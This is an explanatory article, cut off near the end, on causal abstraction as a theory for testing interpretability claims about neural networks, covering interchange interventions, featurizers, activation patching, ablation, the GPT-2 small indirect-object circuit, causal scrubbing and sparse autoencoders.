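# Causal abstraction in interpretability and the non-linear representation dilemma

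## Neural networks and algorithms as causal models

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a more complicated system. Much of the current work on it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal workings. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and anyone with a copy can read every number in it, but a person can learn very little from the numbers alone. Researchers would like to describe the network with a short algorithm over meaningful quantities, and they need a way to tell a true description from a merely plausible one. With causal abstraction, they test a description by changing a quantity in the algorithm, making the matching change inside the network, and checking whether the two changes have the same effect.

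Whether a network matches an algorithm depends heavily on what counts as the matching change. Most researchers assume that a network stores each meaningful quantity along straight directions in its activations (the numbers its units produce), and they search only for matches of that kind. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm, which makes a match uninformative. The dilemma is that linear maps may miss what a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps match anything, and there is no principle for deciding where to stop between them.

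### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables and rules for computing their values. Each variable has a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables, except the inputs, which depend on nothing else in the model. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order until every variable has a value.

An intervention overrides part of the model and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a variable's rule with a constant, so its causes no longer affect it and the change carries through to the variables downstream. Other interventions replace the rule with a different one, so the variable still depends on other variables, but in a new way. Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that ordinary runs cannot, because two models can give the same output for every input yet differ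 in what would happen if an intermediate variable had taken another value.

Most computer programs can easily be described as causal models, with their intermediate results as the variables, and so can neural networks. Each unit in a network is a variable, and its value is a fixed function of a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Overwriting a unit's activation partway through a computation is therefore a hard intervention. Researchers can measure and set every unit's value exactly. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can set the small-scale variables at will.

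Researchers still have to choose what value to set a variable to. The network may never produce an arbitrarily chosen value on its own, and its response to such a value may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The usual solution is an interchange intervention, in which the model processes one input, the base, while a chosen variable is set to the value it would have had on a different input, the source. When applied to a neural network, this is called activation patching.

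### The hierarchical equality task

The standard small example in this literature comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must answer "same" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "different" otherwise. Two circles and two squares are "same", as are a circle with a square and a star with a triangle. Two circles followed by a star and a triangle are "different". David Premack introduced the task in 1983, and psychologists have since used it to test for abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it. Some researchers argued that it requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would not generalise correctly on it.

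An obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. With inputs A₁ to A₄, it needs three further variables:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("different")

Other algorithms give the same answers. One copies the first object into a variable and does all the remaining work in a single step. No record of inputs and outputs could show which of the two a child or a network uses.

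### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, constructed a thirteen-variable network whose weights implement the algorithm of two checks and a comparison. It has four inputs x₁ to x₄, a hidden layer u₁ to u₄, another hidden layer v₁ to v₄, and one output y. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Written out, the weights amount to this:

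- u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄) and v₂ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) and v₄ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄)
- y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

The answer is "same" when y is 0 and "different" when y is above 0.

Units u₁ and u₂ together represent the algorithm's variable B₁. Both units are 0 if x₁ and x₂ are equal; otherwise, exactly one is positive. Units u₃ and u₄ represent B₂ in the same way. Units v₁ to v₄ correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

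An interchange intervention tests this reading. Suppose every object is 0 or 1, the base is (1,1,0,0), and the source is (1,0,0,0). The intervention replaces the state of the first pair in the base run with its state from the source run. This state is u₁ and u₂ in the network and B₁ in the algorithm.

| Run | u₁ to u₄ | v₁ to v₄ | y | Network | B₁, B₂, C | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
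| Base (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same | 1, 1, 1 | same |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different | 0, 1, 0 | different |
| Base, first pair from source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different | 0, 1, 0 | different |

The output changes from "same" to "different" in both models, but the patch might merely have copied the source's answer. A second example tests this, using the base (0,1,1,1) and the source (1,1,0,1). Both inputs yield "different" on their own, so copying the source's answer would leave the output unchanged. Moving the first pair's units from source to base leaves all four u units at 0, so y is 0 and the network outputs "same". The algorithm also outputs "same", because B₁ and B₂ are now both 1.

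The agreement extends to every interchange intervention on these units, because the weights make the v units depend on u₁ and u₂ only through their sum, a = u₁ + u₂, and on u₃ and u₄ only through b = u₃ + u₄. Each sum is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal pair, regardless of which input it comes from. The output is ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), which is 0 when a and b are equal and 0.01 when they differ.

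The term |a − b| would be enough for binary objects, but the subtraction is needed when objects are arbitrary numbers. For the input (0,3,0,1), both pairs are unequal, but the gaps are 3 and 1, so |a − b| is 2 and would wrongly indicate "different". Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the output back to 0.

The rival algorithm that copies the first object fails on this hidden layer. Both u₁ and u₂ are 0 whether the first pair is (0,0) or (1,1), so the first object cannot be recovered from the layer. A coarser algorithm that computes B₁ and leaves everything else to the final step does match, because it only leaves out B₂. A network can therefore have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

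### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

The theory behind such comparisons is older than its application to neural networks. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, wanted to know when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system, as a model of gas molecules and a model of temperature and pressure may do. Their answer was a relation they named exact transformation. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. A function τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and a function ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Run(L, i) for the state that L reaches under the intervention i. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

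τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

If we intervene on the detailed, low-level model, run it, and translate the result into a high-level state, we must get the same state as if we had translated the intervention first and then run the simple, high-level model.

The equation fails for total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Experiments that changed it through diet reached contradictory conclusions because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total, but the effect on the heart depends on which one it raises. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, whatever high-level rules we choose.

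In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) considered exact transformation too permissive. It was defined for models with probabilities, and a convenient choice of probabilities could hide real differences between two models. So could a convenient choice of ω, which the modeller could pick separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter notions in which τ determines ω. They expected the strictest, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic form of causal abstraction.

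In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. Low-level variables not used for any high-level variable form a leftover group. For each high-level variable, a function π computes its value from the values in its group. The groups and π functions determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation above holds for this τ and ω. The hand-built network satisfies this definition, with {u₁, u₂} as the group for B₁, {u₃, u₄} as the group for B₂, and the v units left over. For B₁, the function π gives 1 if u₁ and u₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

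The domain of that last function, π, must be restricted. Suppose someone sets u₁ and u₂ both to 5, with the second pair equal. Because the units are equal, π would map them to "equal" for the first pair and the algorithm would output "same", but the network's output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, or "different". No input produces that state, because at most one of the two units can be positive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave π undefined for any values that the network does not reach on some input. The abstraction claim then covers interchange interventions, but not ones like setting both units to 5. For a version of the network with three shapes instead of two values, they checked by computer every case in the resulting domain, including the 531,441 ways of combining a base with two sources.

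Every claim of abstraction includes a list of permitted interventions. Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters in three groups and a high-level model that records only each group's total. The model accurately predicts the effect of showing the voters an advertisement. However, it cannot represent forcing voter number three to vote yes, because no intervention on the totals clearly corresponds to that.

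Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied these ideas to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They showed that the abstraction relation holds when interchange interventions on the matched parts of the two models have equivalent effects, which researchers can test by experiment.

### Measuring a partial match

Networks trained on real tasks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern, had already turned the all-or-nothing relation into a matter of degree. For neural networks the usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The hand-built network scores 100 per cent. If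 the base and the source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, and IIA is just the share of inputs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final outputs, and its value depends on which base and source inputs the researcher samples. It also needs a baseline, since guessing would achieve about 50 per cent on a balanced task with two answers.

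### Why trained networks need a featurizer

Each unit in the hand-built network's first hidden layer serves only one pair of objects. Training seldom produces this kind of organization. Work in the 1980s had already found that neural networks tend to spread information over many units, with each unit helping to represent several things at once. Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of units, which such a network may not have.

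Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two hidden units that computes "p and q". The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden units hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and it is correct on all four inputs. The natural algorithm stores p and q in separate variables and combines them. Suppose h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. Patching p from the source (1,1) into the base (0,1) gives the algorithm "true and true", so it outputs "true". In the network, the same patch changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

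The hidden units together encode both inputs, but along directions rotated from the unit axes. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. For the base input, these values are 0 and 1. Replacing the 0 with the source's 1 and rotating forward again changes the hidden units to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network correctly outputs "true".

Without the rotation, that patch is the only failure among the sixteen combinations of base and source, so the mistaken reading of h₁ as p still has an IIA of 15/16, or 94 per cent. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would get 12 of the 16 right.

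The rotation in this example is a featurizer, a map from a layer's activations to the features on which the researcher intervenes. Sutter and colleagues call it an alignment map, and Geiger, Harding and Icard call it a translation. An interchange intervention with a featurizer applies the map to the activations of both base and source, replaces the chosen features of the base with those of the source, applies the inverse map, and runs the rest of the network on the resulting activations. The map must be invertible for the inverse step to work, and invertibility also ensures that the features contain exactly the same information as the activations.

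This is no longer a hard intervention on the units, because changing one feature moves both h₁ and h₂, and both still depend partly on the base input. It behaves like a hard intervention on the features, though. Setting two different features gives the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice leaves only the later value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take these two properties as the mark of separable parts, so they treat features as variables in their own right.

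A network trained on hierarchical equality shows how much the choice of featurizer can matter. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, then froze it and searched its first hidden layer for the two equality checks. They learned the rotation with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a featurizer by gradient descent to raise the IIA. The best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00. The best alternative that used whole units reached 0.73, and a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring units reached at most 0.60. These are the best results of three runs, scored on the same data that trained the rotation, so the perfect score is somewhat optimistic. The gap is still large, and without the rotation a researcher might well have concluded that the network did not use the algorithm.

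### Abstraction under translation

Most current work relies on abstraction under translation. An algorithm H is an abstraction under translation of a network L if some featurizer from a stated class re-describes L so that H is a constructive abstraction of the re-described model. Sutter and colleagues call this distributed abstraction, and they require the featurizer to act on each layer separately so that it respects the order of computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer abstraction under translation as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm.

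The class of featurizers is part of the definition. If it contains only the identity map, which leaves the units unchanged, the definition reduces to plain constructive abstraction. The class could instead contain rotations, all invertible linear maps, or invertible neural networks, which allow non-linear transformations of the activations. A larger class lets a given network match more algorithms.

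Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows how far this can go. It solves the hierarchical equality task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No variable in the circuit records whether the second pair is equal, but this can be recovered from D₁ and D₂ together, because the second pair is equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. A featurizer that keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with a variable recording whether D₁ and D₂ are the same is invertible, and it turns this circuit into the algorithm with two separate equality checks. Setting B₁ to 0 in the algorithm then corresponds to a rather elaborate operation on the circuit, which fixes D₁ at 0 and rebuilds D₂ so that it computes whether the second pair is unequal.

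This featurizer is not linear, so a researcher who allowed only rotations could not use it. One who allowed every invertible map would have to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, even though it never visibly performs half of the algorithm's intermediate steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say so. The definition does not determine whether the circuit implements the algorithm until someone fixes the class of allowed featurizers.

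## Patching, ablation and circuit analysis as tests of causal abstraction

Many interpretability methods avoid choosing a featurizer by intervening on a network's own parts, such as its units, layers or attention heads. These methods developed separately, and researchers do not use their names consistently. For example, some use "activation patching" only for interchange interventions, while others also use it for setting activations to zero. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argued that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations without a shared theory, which made it hard to measure progress.

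Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry about "just-so" stories, explanations that sound plausible but have no connection to what happens inside the network. To avoid them, they restate each method as a claim that a high-level causal model is an abstraction of the network. For most methods in this section, that model is surprisingly small.

### Patching and mediation

Mediation analysis, which comes from the wider study of causal inference, gives a precise account of what activation patching measures. Suppose the input changes from x to x′, and Z is the part of interest. There are three effects to compare:

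- total effect: the output on x′, minus the output on x
- indirect effect through Z: the output on x with Z set to its value on x′, minus the output on x
- direct effect around Z: the output on x′ with Z held at its value on x, minus the output on x

If the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, Z is a complete mediator. The network then has a three-variable abstraction, a chain from input to Z to output with no arrow that bypasses Z. The allowed interventions are choosing an input and overwriting Z with its value from another input. Complete mediation does not establish what Z represents, because the values of Z in the chain are still raw activations.

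The hand-built network for hierarchical equality shows why the choice of inputs matters. Let Z be the units u₁ and u₂, which handle the first pair. Changing the input from (1,1,0,0) to (1,0,0,0) raises y from 0 to 0.01, and the whole effect is indirect. Changing it to (1,0,0,1) instead makes both pairs unequal, so y stays at 0 and the total effect is zero. But the direct and indirect effects are each 0.01, because either change alone would leave one pair equal and the other unequal. A researcher who varied only the first pair would wrongly conclude that u₁ and u₂ completely mediate the answer.

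Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related technique, causal tracing, in 2022 to look for where GPT-2 stores facts. The researcher corrupts a run with random noise, then restores clean activations one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. The implied model is again a chain through the restored part, but the permitted interventions now include noisy values that no input produces. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) objected that noise takes the network into unfamiliar states, and that it may have no effect where activations are much larger than the noise.

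### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component by removing its normal contribution to see what the network can do without it, much as neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. They replace the component's activation with zero, with its mean over many inputs, or with its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling ablation).

The implied high-level causal model has an input, an output and a switch that records whether the researcher has ablated the component. The output is the network's normal output when the switch is off and the impaired behaviour the researcher expects when it is on. For example, erasing the concept "dog" from an image captioner should make its captions wrong only for pictures of dogs. The researcher can intervene only by choosing an input and flipping the switch. If the captions fail as expected, the experiment shows that the network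 uses the component for dogs, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the high-level model has no variable for the concept itself, so the experiment cannot show how the network uses that concept.

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on a component's average activation. The mean preserves that average but may be a value that never occurs. For example, a unit that is always +1 or −1 can have a mean of 0. Redwood Research favours resampling, which uses the component's value on a random input, because the claim under test is usually that the component carries no information relevant to the task. The network does produce the resampled value, but that value is unrelated to the current input.

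### A circuit for indirect objects

A circuit is a part of the network that suffices for some behaviour, meaning that the network still produces the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The claim that a set of components is a circuit can be expressed as another causal model with a switch, which here records whether the researcher has cut off the rest of the network. When the switch is on, the output must still be correct for inputs that call for the behaviour, but it can be anything for other inputs.

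The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In the task, indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The main measure was the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56.

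A simple algorithm for the task finds all the names, discards any that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, and three of these groups correspond to the main steps:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first "John" and record its position.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They use this record to turn the name mover heads away from "John".
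- Name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same position information by another route. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Backup name movers normally do little but take over if the regular name movers fail.

To trace the connections, they introduced path patching, which isolates the direct effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. First, they compute the value the receiver would take if only the sender had seen the source input and the other heads kept their base values. Then they run the base input again with the receiver set to that value. The source sentences replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated. Geiger and colleagues classify path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, since the value patched in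 the second run comes from a run that was itself patched. A large effect is evidence for an arrow from sender to receiver in the implied algorithm. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the technique into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a network matter.

Wang and colleagues also used patching to test what the duplicate token and induction heads represent. Patching these heads using sentences with altered position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the figure was below 8 per cent. These heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and hardly any information about the name itself. Ablating the heads could not have shown which kind of information they pass on.

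### How well the circuit did

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria. The first, faithfulness, is whether the circuit performs like the full model. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its mean over the three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit backup components. Removing all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two remained similar. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or entire groups. However, a greedy search for damaging sets found some that produced gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as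 large as the model's original logit difference, which shows that the circuit omits something that matters under those interventions.

A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing that head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit. This can happen, for example, when omitting heads that lower the right answer's logit offsets omitting others that raise it.

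The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse it. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while an extra sentence about John left it at 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit.

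Later work has found much smaller sets of heads for the same task. By the measure used in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), three heads are enough in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.9, and four at 0.95. Two are enough at 0.9 in each of five models that other researchers trained with the same architecture but different random seeds. The size of the circuit thus depends on the test as well as the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows that changing only the replacement value can greatly change a circuit's score. Its circuits for the docstring task were built for interchange ablation. Under mean ablation, two of them, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while another, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92.

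### Scoring an approximate match

Results such as "87 per cent" call for a graded version of causal abstraction. An approximate abstraction scores how close the two sides of the exact transformation equation are:

score = S over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i))).

Sim measures the similarity or distance between two high-level states, P gives the probability of each intervention, and S summarises the results, for example by an average or a maximum. The researcher chooses all three.

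An arithmetic example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model rounds each down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 13 and 25, the true sum of 38 rounds down to 30, which matches the high-level model's 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40, but the high-level model still gives 30. If all final digits are equally likely, they add up to ten or more in 45 of 100 cases, and the error is then 10. The approximation is therefore wrong by 4.5 on average and by 10 at worst, and it is exactly right 55 per cent of the time.

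Interchange intervention accuracy is the version that counts exact matches between final outputs and averages them. Circuit studies tend to use continuous measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is average performance, M the full model, C the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers all of the performance that ablating everything would destroy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead measures how far the circuit's output probabilities diverge from the model's, and compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 of its circuits beat all of their random rivals. That is a useful check, though a rather low bar for an explanation.

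### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing gives a single score to an entire hypothesis, which consists of a simple graph and a mapping from its nodes to parts of the network. Working back from the output, the procedure replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the hand-built network implements the algorithm with two equality checks, and the input is (1,1,0,0). Its first pair is equal, so u₁ and u₂ may take their values from any input whose first pair is equal, such as (0,0,1,0). Units u₃ and u₄ may take theirs from a different input whose second pair is equal, such as (0,1,1,1). Anything the hypothesis leaves out takes its value from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "same".

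Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, whereas an interchange intervention changes a variable in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore model causal scrubbing with a switch as well, which is "on" when the researcher has scrubbed the network.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It measured how much of the model's performance each hypothesis recovered, with 100 per cent being the model's normal loss and 0 per cent its loss when the labels are shuffled. Two hypotheses recovered 88 and 84 per cent, and a more specific one that combined them recovered 72 per cent. Redwood also studied induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The standard account of the heads responsible recovered only 35 per cent, and a revised account with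 additional pathways recovered 86 per cent.

It is unclear how good such scores are. A few months later, one of the authors admitted to being confused about what the numbers meant and proposed judging explanations by their practical use, such as for constructing inputs that fool the model. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested it on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. They found that it recognised correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but they also reported limitations.

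### Where the tests disagree

Even if all these methods test causal abstraction, they do not all accept the same explanations. For example, suppose a network decides whether a number lies between 5 and 10. Five identical units each compute the full answer, and the output is the majority vote. Under a false explanation, two units check that the number is at least 5, two check that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The output is "yes" if at least four of the five checks succeed. This explanation gives the right answer for every number.

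Early studies patched only one variable at a time. Suppose the base is 7 and the source is 1. After any single patch, the network still has at least four "yes" votes and the explanation still has at least four successful checks, so both output "yes". Their outputs also match for every other base and source, so the false explanation gets a perfect score. Patching both of the supposed "at least 5" units together leaves the network with three "yes" votes out of five, so it outputs "yes". The explanation has only three successful checks, one too few, so it outputs "no".

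Causal scrubbing also shows that this explanation is wrong. Because 18 is at least 5, scrubbing may replace the values of the two supposed "at least 5" units with their values from a run on 18, which count towards "no". If the data consist of 1, 7 and 18 in equal numbers, scrubbing changes the answer for 7 from "yes" to "no" five times in sixteen.

Scrubbing can also fail to reject a false hypothesis. One such hypothesis about the hand-built network is that u₁ and u₂ store all four objects, as do u₃ and u₄, and that the output step reads the second pair from u₁ and u₂ and the first pair from u₃ and u₄. Only an identical input agrees with the current one on all four objects, so scrubbing changes nothing and the hypothesis scores 100 per cent. An interchange intervention refutes it. With base (1,1,0,0) and source (1,0,0,0), if the hypothesis were true, patching u₁ and u₂ would bring in the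 source's second pair, whose objects are equal, and leave the answer at "same", but the network's answer changes to "different".

A third test, locally consistent abstraction, checks one computational step at a time. Translating the network's values into the algorithm's and then applying the algorithm's rule must give the same result as running one step of the network and then translating. Unlike the other two tests, which compare only outputs, this one requires an explicit translation for every intermediate variable. The table shows the results for the crossed-over explanation and two others. In the local test, all values in a step come from the same input.

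| False or incomplete explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group of units stores all four objects, with the pairs crossed over | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The network averages two identical copies of a computation, and the explanation includes only one | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A unit that is always 0 and affects nothing stores the first object | Passes | Passes | Fails |

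The tests can also give different measures of how wrong an explanation is. If a network simulated a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the algorithm did the same with 32-bit numbers, the local error at each step would be tiny. Over a long simulation, these errors would grow until the outputs were unrelated, and a test on outputs would reject the algorithm completely.

An exact causal abstraction passes both the interchange test and the local test, but each checks only part of what the definition requires. Causal scrubbing corresponds less closely to the definition. It gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs than ordinary interventions on the network allow. It may therefore reject an explanation because of states that those interventions never produce.

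The common language makes such differences easy to locate, because each method has to specify a high-level model, a way of matching states and interventions, a set of permitted interventions and a score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses this format to evaluate hand-written algorithms, circuits and pruned networks by one procedure. The theory does not determine these choices, and researchers still disagree about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, proposes another unified framework for evaluation.

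Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. If a network averages two identical copies of a computation, describing one copy is enough to predict the network's answer on every ordinary input. Predicting what happens when that copy is damaged requires knowing about the other one too. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name mover heads take over when the main name movers are ablated.

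## Learned subspaces, sparse autoencoders and steering as causal abstraction

Patching, ablation and circuit analysis mostly work with a network's existing parts. If the network spreads a variable over many units, researchers first re-describe the activations and then intervene on the new description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat each way of re-describing the activations as a choice of featurizer, so the same definition of abstraction applies to these methods.

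### The common recipe

At a layer with activations h, the methods share four steps:

1. Apply the featurizer F to get the features, f = F(h).
2. Change some of the features and keep the others, which gives f′.
3. Apply the inverse to get new activations, h′ = F⁻¹(f′).
4. Let the network compute its remaining layers from h′.

The 20-degree rotation of the "p and q" network followed this procedure. The methods differ in where F comes from, which features the researcher changes, and what the new values are.

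| Method | Featurizer | Features changed | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron mask | None (the units are the features) | Units selected by a trained mask | From a source input |
| Principal components | Rotation onto the directions of greatest variation | Selected afterwards | From a source input |
| Linear probe | Rotation that separates the probe's directions from the rest | The probe's directions | From a source input |
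| Concept erasure | Rotation that separates a concept's directions from the rest | The concept's directions | A constant, such as zero |
| Sparse autoencoder | Encoder, with a decoder as its approximate inverse | Selected afterwards | From a source input, or chosen by hand |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Rotation trained to match an algorithm | Assigned to variables before training | From a source input |
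| Steering vector | Rotation with the vector's direction as one axis | The position along that axis | The old value plus a constant |

### From fixing values to replacing mechanisms

Fixing a feature acts as a hard intervention on the feature but not on the network's own units. Suppose a researcher sets the feature for p to 1 in the "p and q" network. Rotating back gives the hidden units these values:

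- new h₁ = 0.94 + 0.12h₁ − 0.32h₂
- new h₂ = 0.34 − 0.32h₁ + 0.88h₂

On the right-hand side, h₁ and h₂ are the values that the original rules produce. Each unit's new rule therefore builds on the original rules, and the information about q is preserved.

To cover such cases, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a more general intervention, called an interventional, which is a function that takes the old rules and returns new ones. Suppose Y is true when X is above 5. A hard intervention could set Y to true, and a soft intervention could give Y the rule "X is at most 5". An interventional could negate whatever rule Y already has. Negating twice restores the original rule, but a second hard intervention on Y only replaces the value set by the first.

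The definition of an interventional is very loose, since it allows any change that turns one causal model into another with the same variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore look for families of interventionals that behave like hard interventions. Their example is a variable that holds a whole number. Replacing its tens digit with 9 turns 472 into 492. Edits to different digits can be made in any order with the same result, and a second edit to the tens digit replaces the first. The digits therefore qualify as variables, although the original model has a variable only for the whole number.

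Rotated features qualify for the same reason. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any invertible re-description of a causal model is an exact transformation of it, in which fixing a feature corresponds to changing the original model's mechanisms. The model becomes simpler only when the researcher then groups features into an algorithm's variables and ignores the rest.

### Masks, principal components, probes and erasure

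Differential binary masking uses the network's units as features and learns which to patch. It trains a mask by gradient descent so that the patched network gives the algorithm's output. The same procedure can select among other kinds of features, as long as the featurizer is differentiable.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Keeping all the components gives a full rotation, so it can be inverted exactly. However, the method doesn't take concepts into account, and the network may make little use of a high-variance direction. A researcher still has to identify which components matter, for instance by training a mask over them.

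A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. The standard objection to probing is that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. In the causal abstraction framework, the probe's directions become the first few features, and perpendicular directions complete the rotation. An interchange intervention on the first few features then tests whether the network relies on them.

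Concept erasure can use the same rotation, but it overwrites the concept's features with a constant. Replacing them with features from a source input is a stricter test, because the algorithm must then predict a specific new answer rather than just a failure.

### Sparse autoencoders and the part they miss

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns n activations into a much larger number of features, and a decoder D, which turns the features back into activations. Training minimises

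reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the features' absolute values).

The second term pushes most features to zero on any input, in the hope that each active feature stands for a recognisable concept. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as approximate transformations of the network because the reconstruction error is never zero in practice. If the decoder inverted the encoder perfectly, the pair would be an ordinary featurizer.

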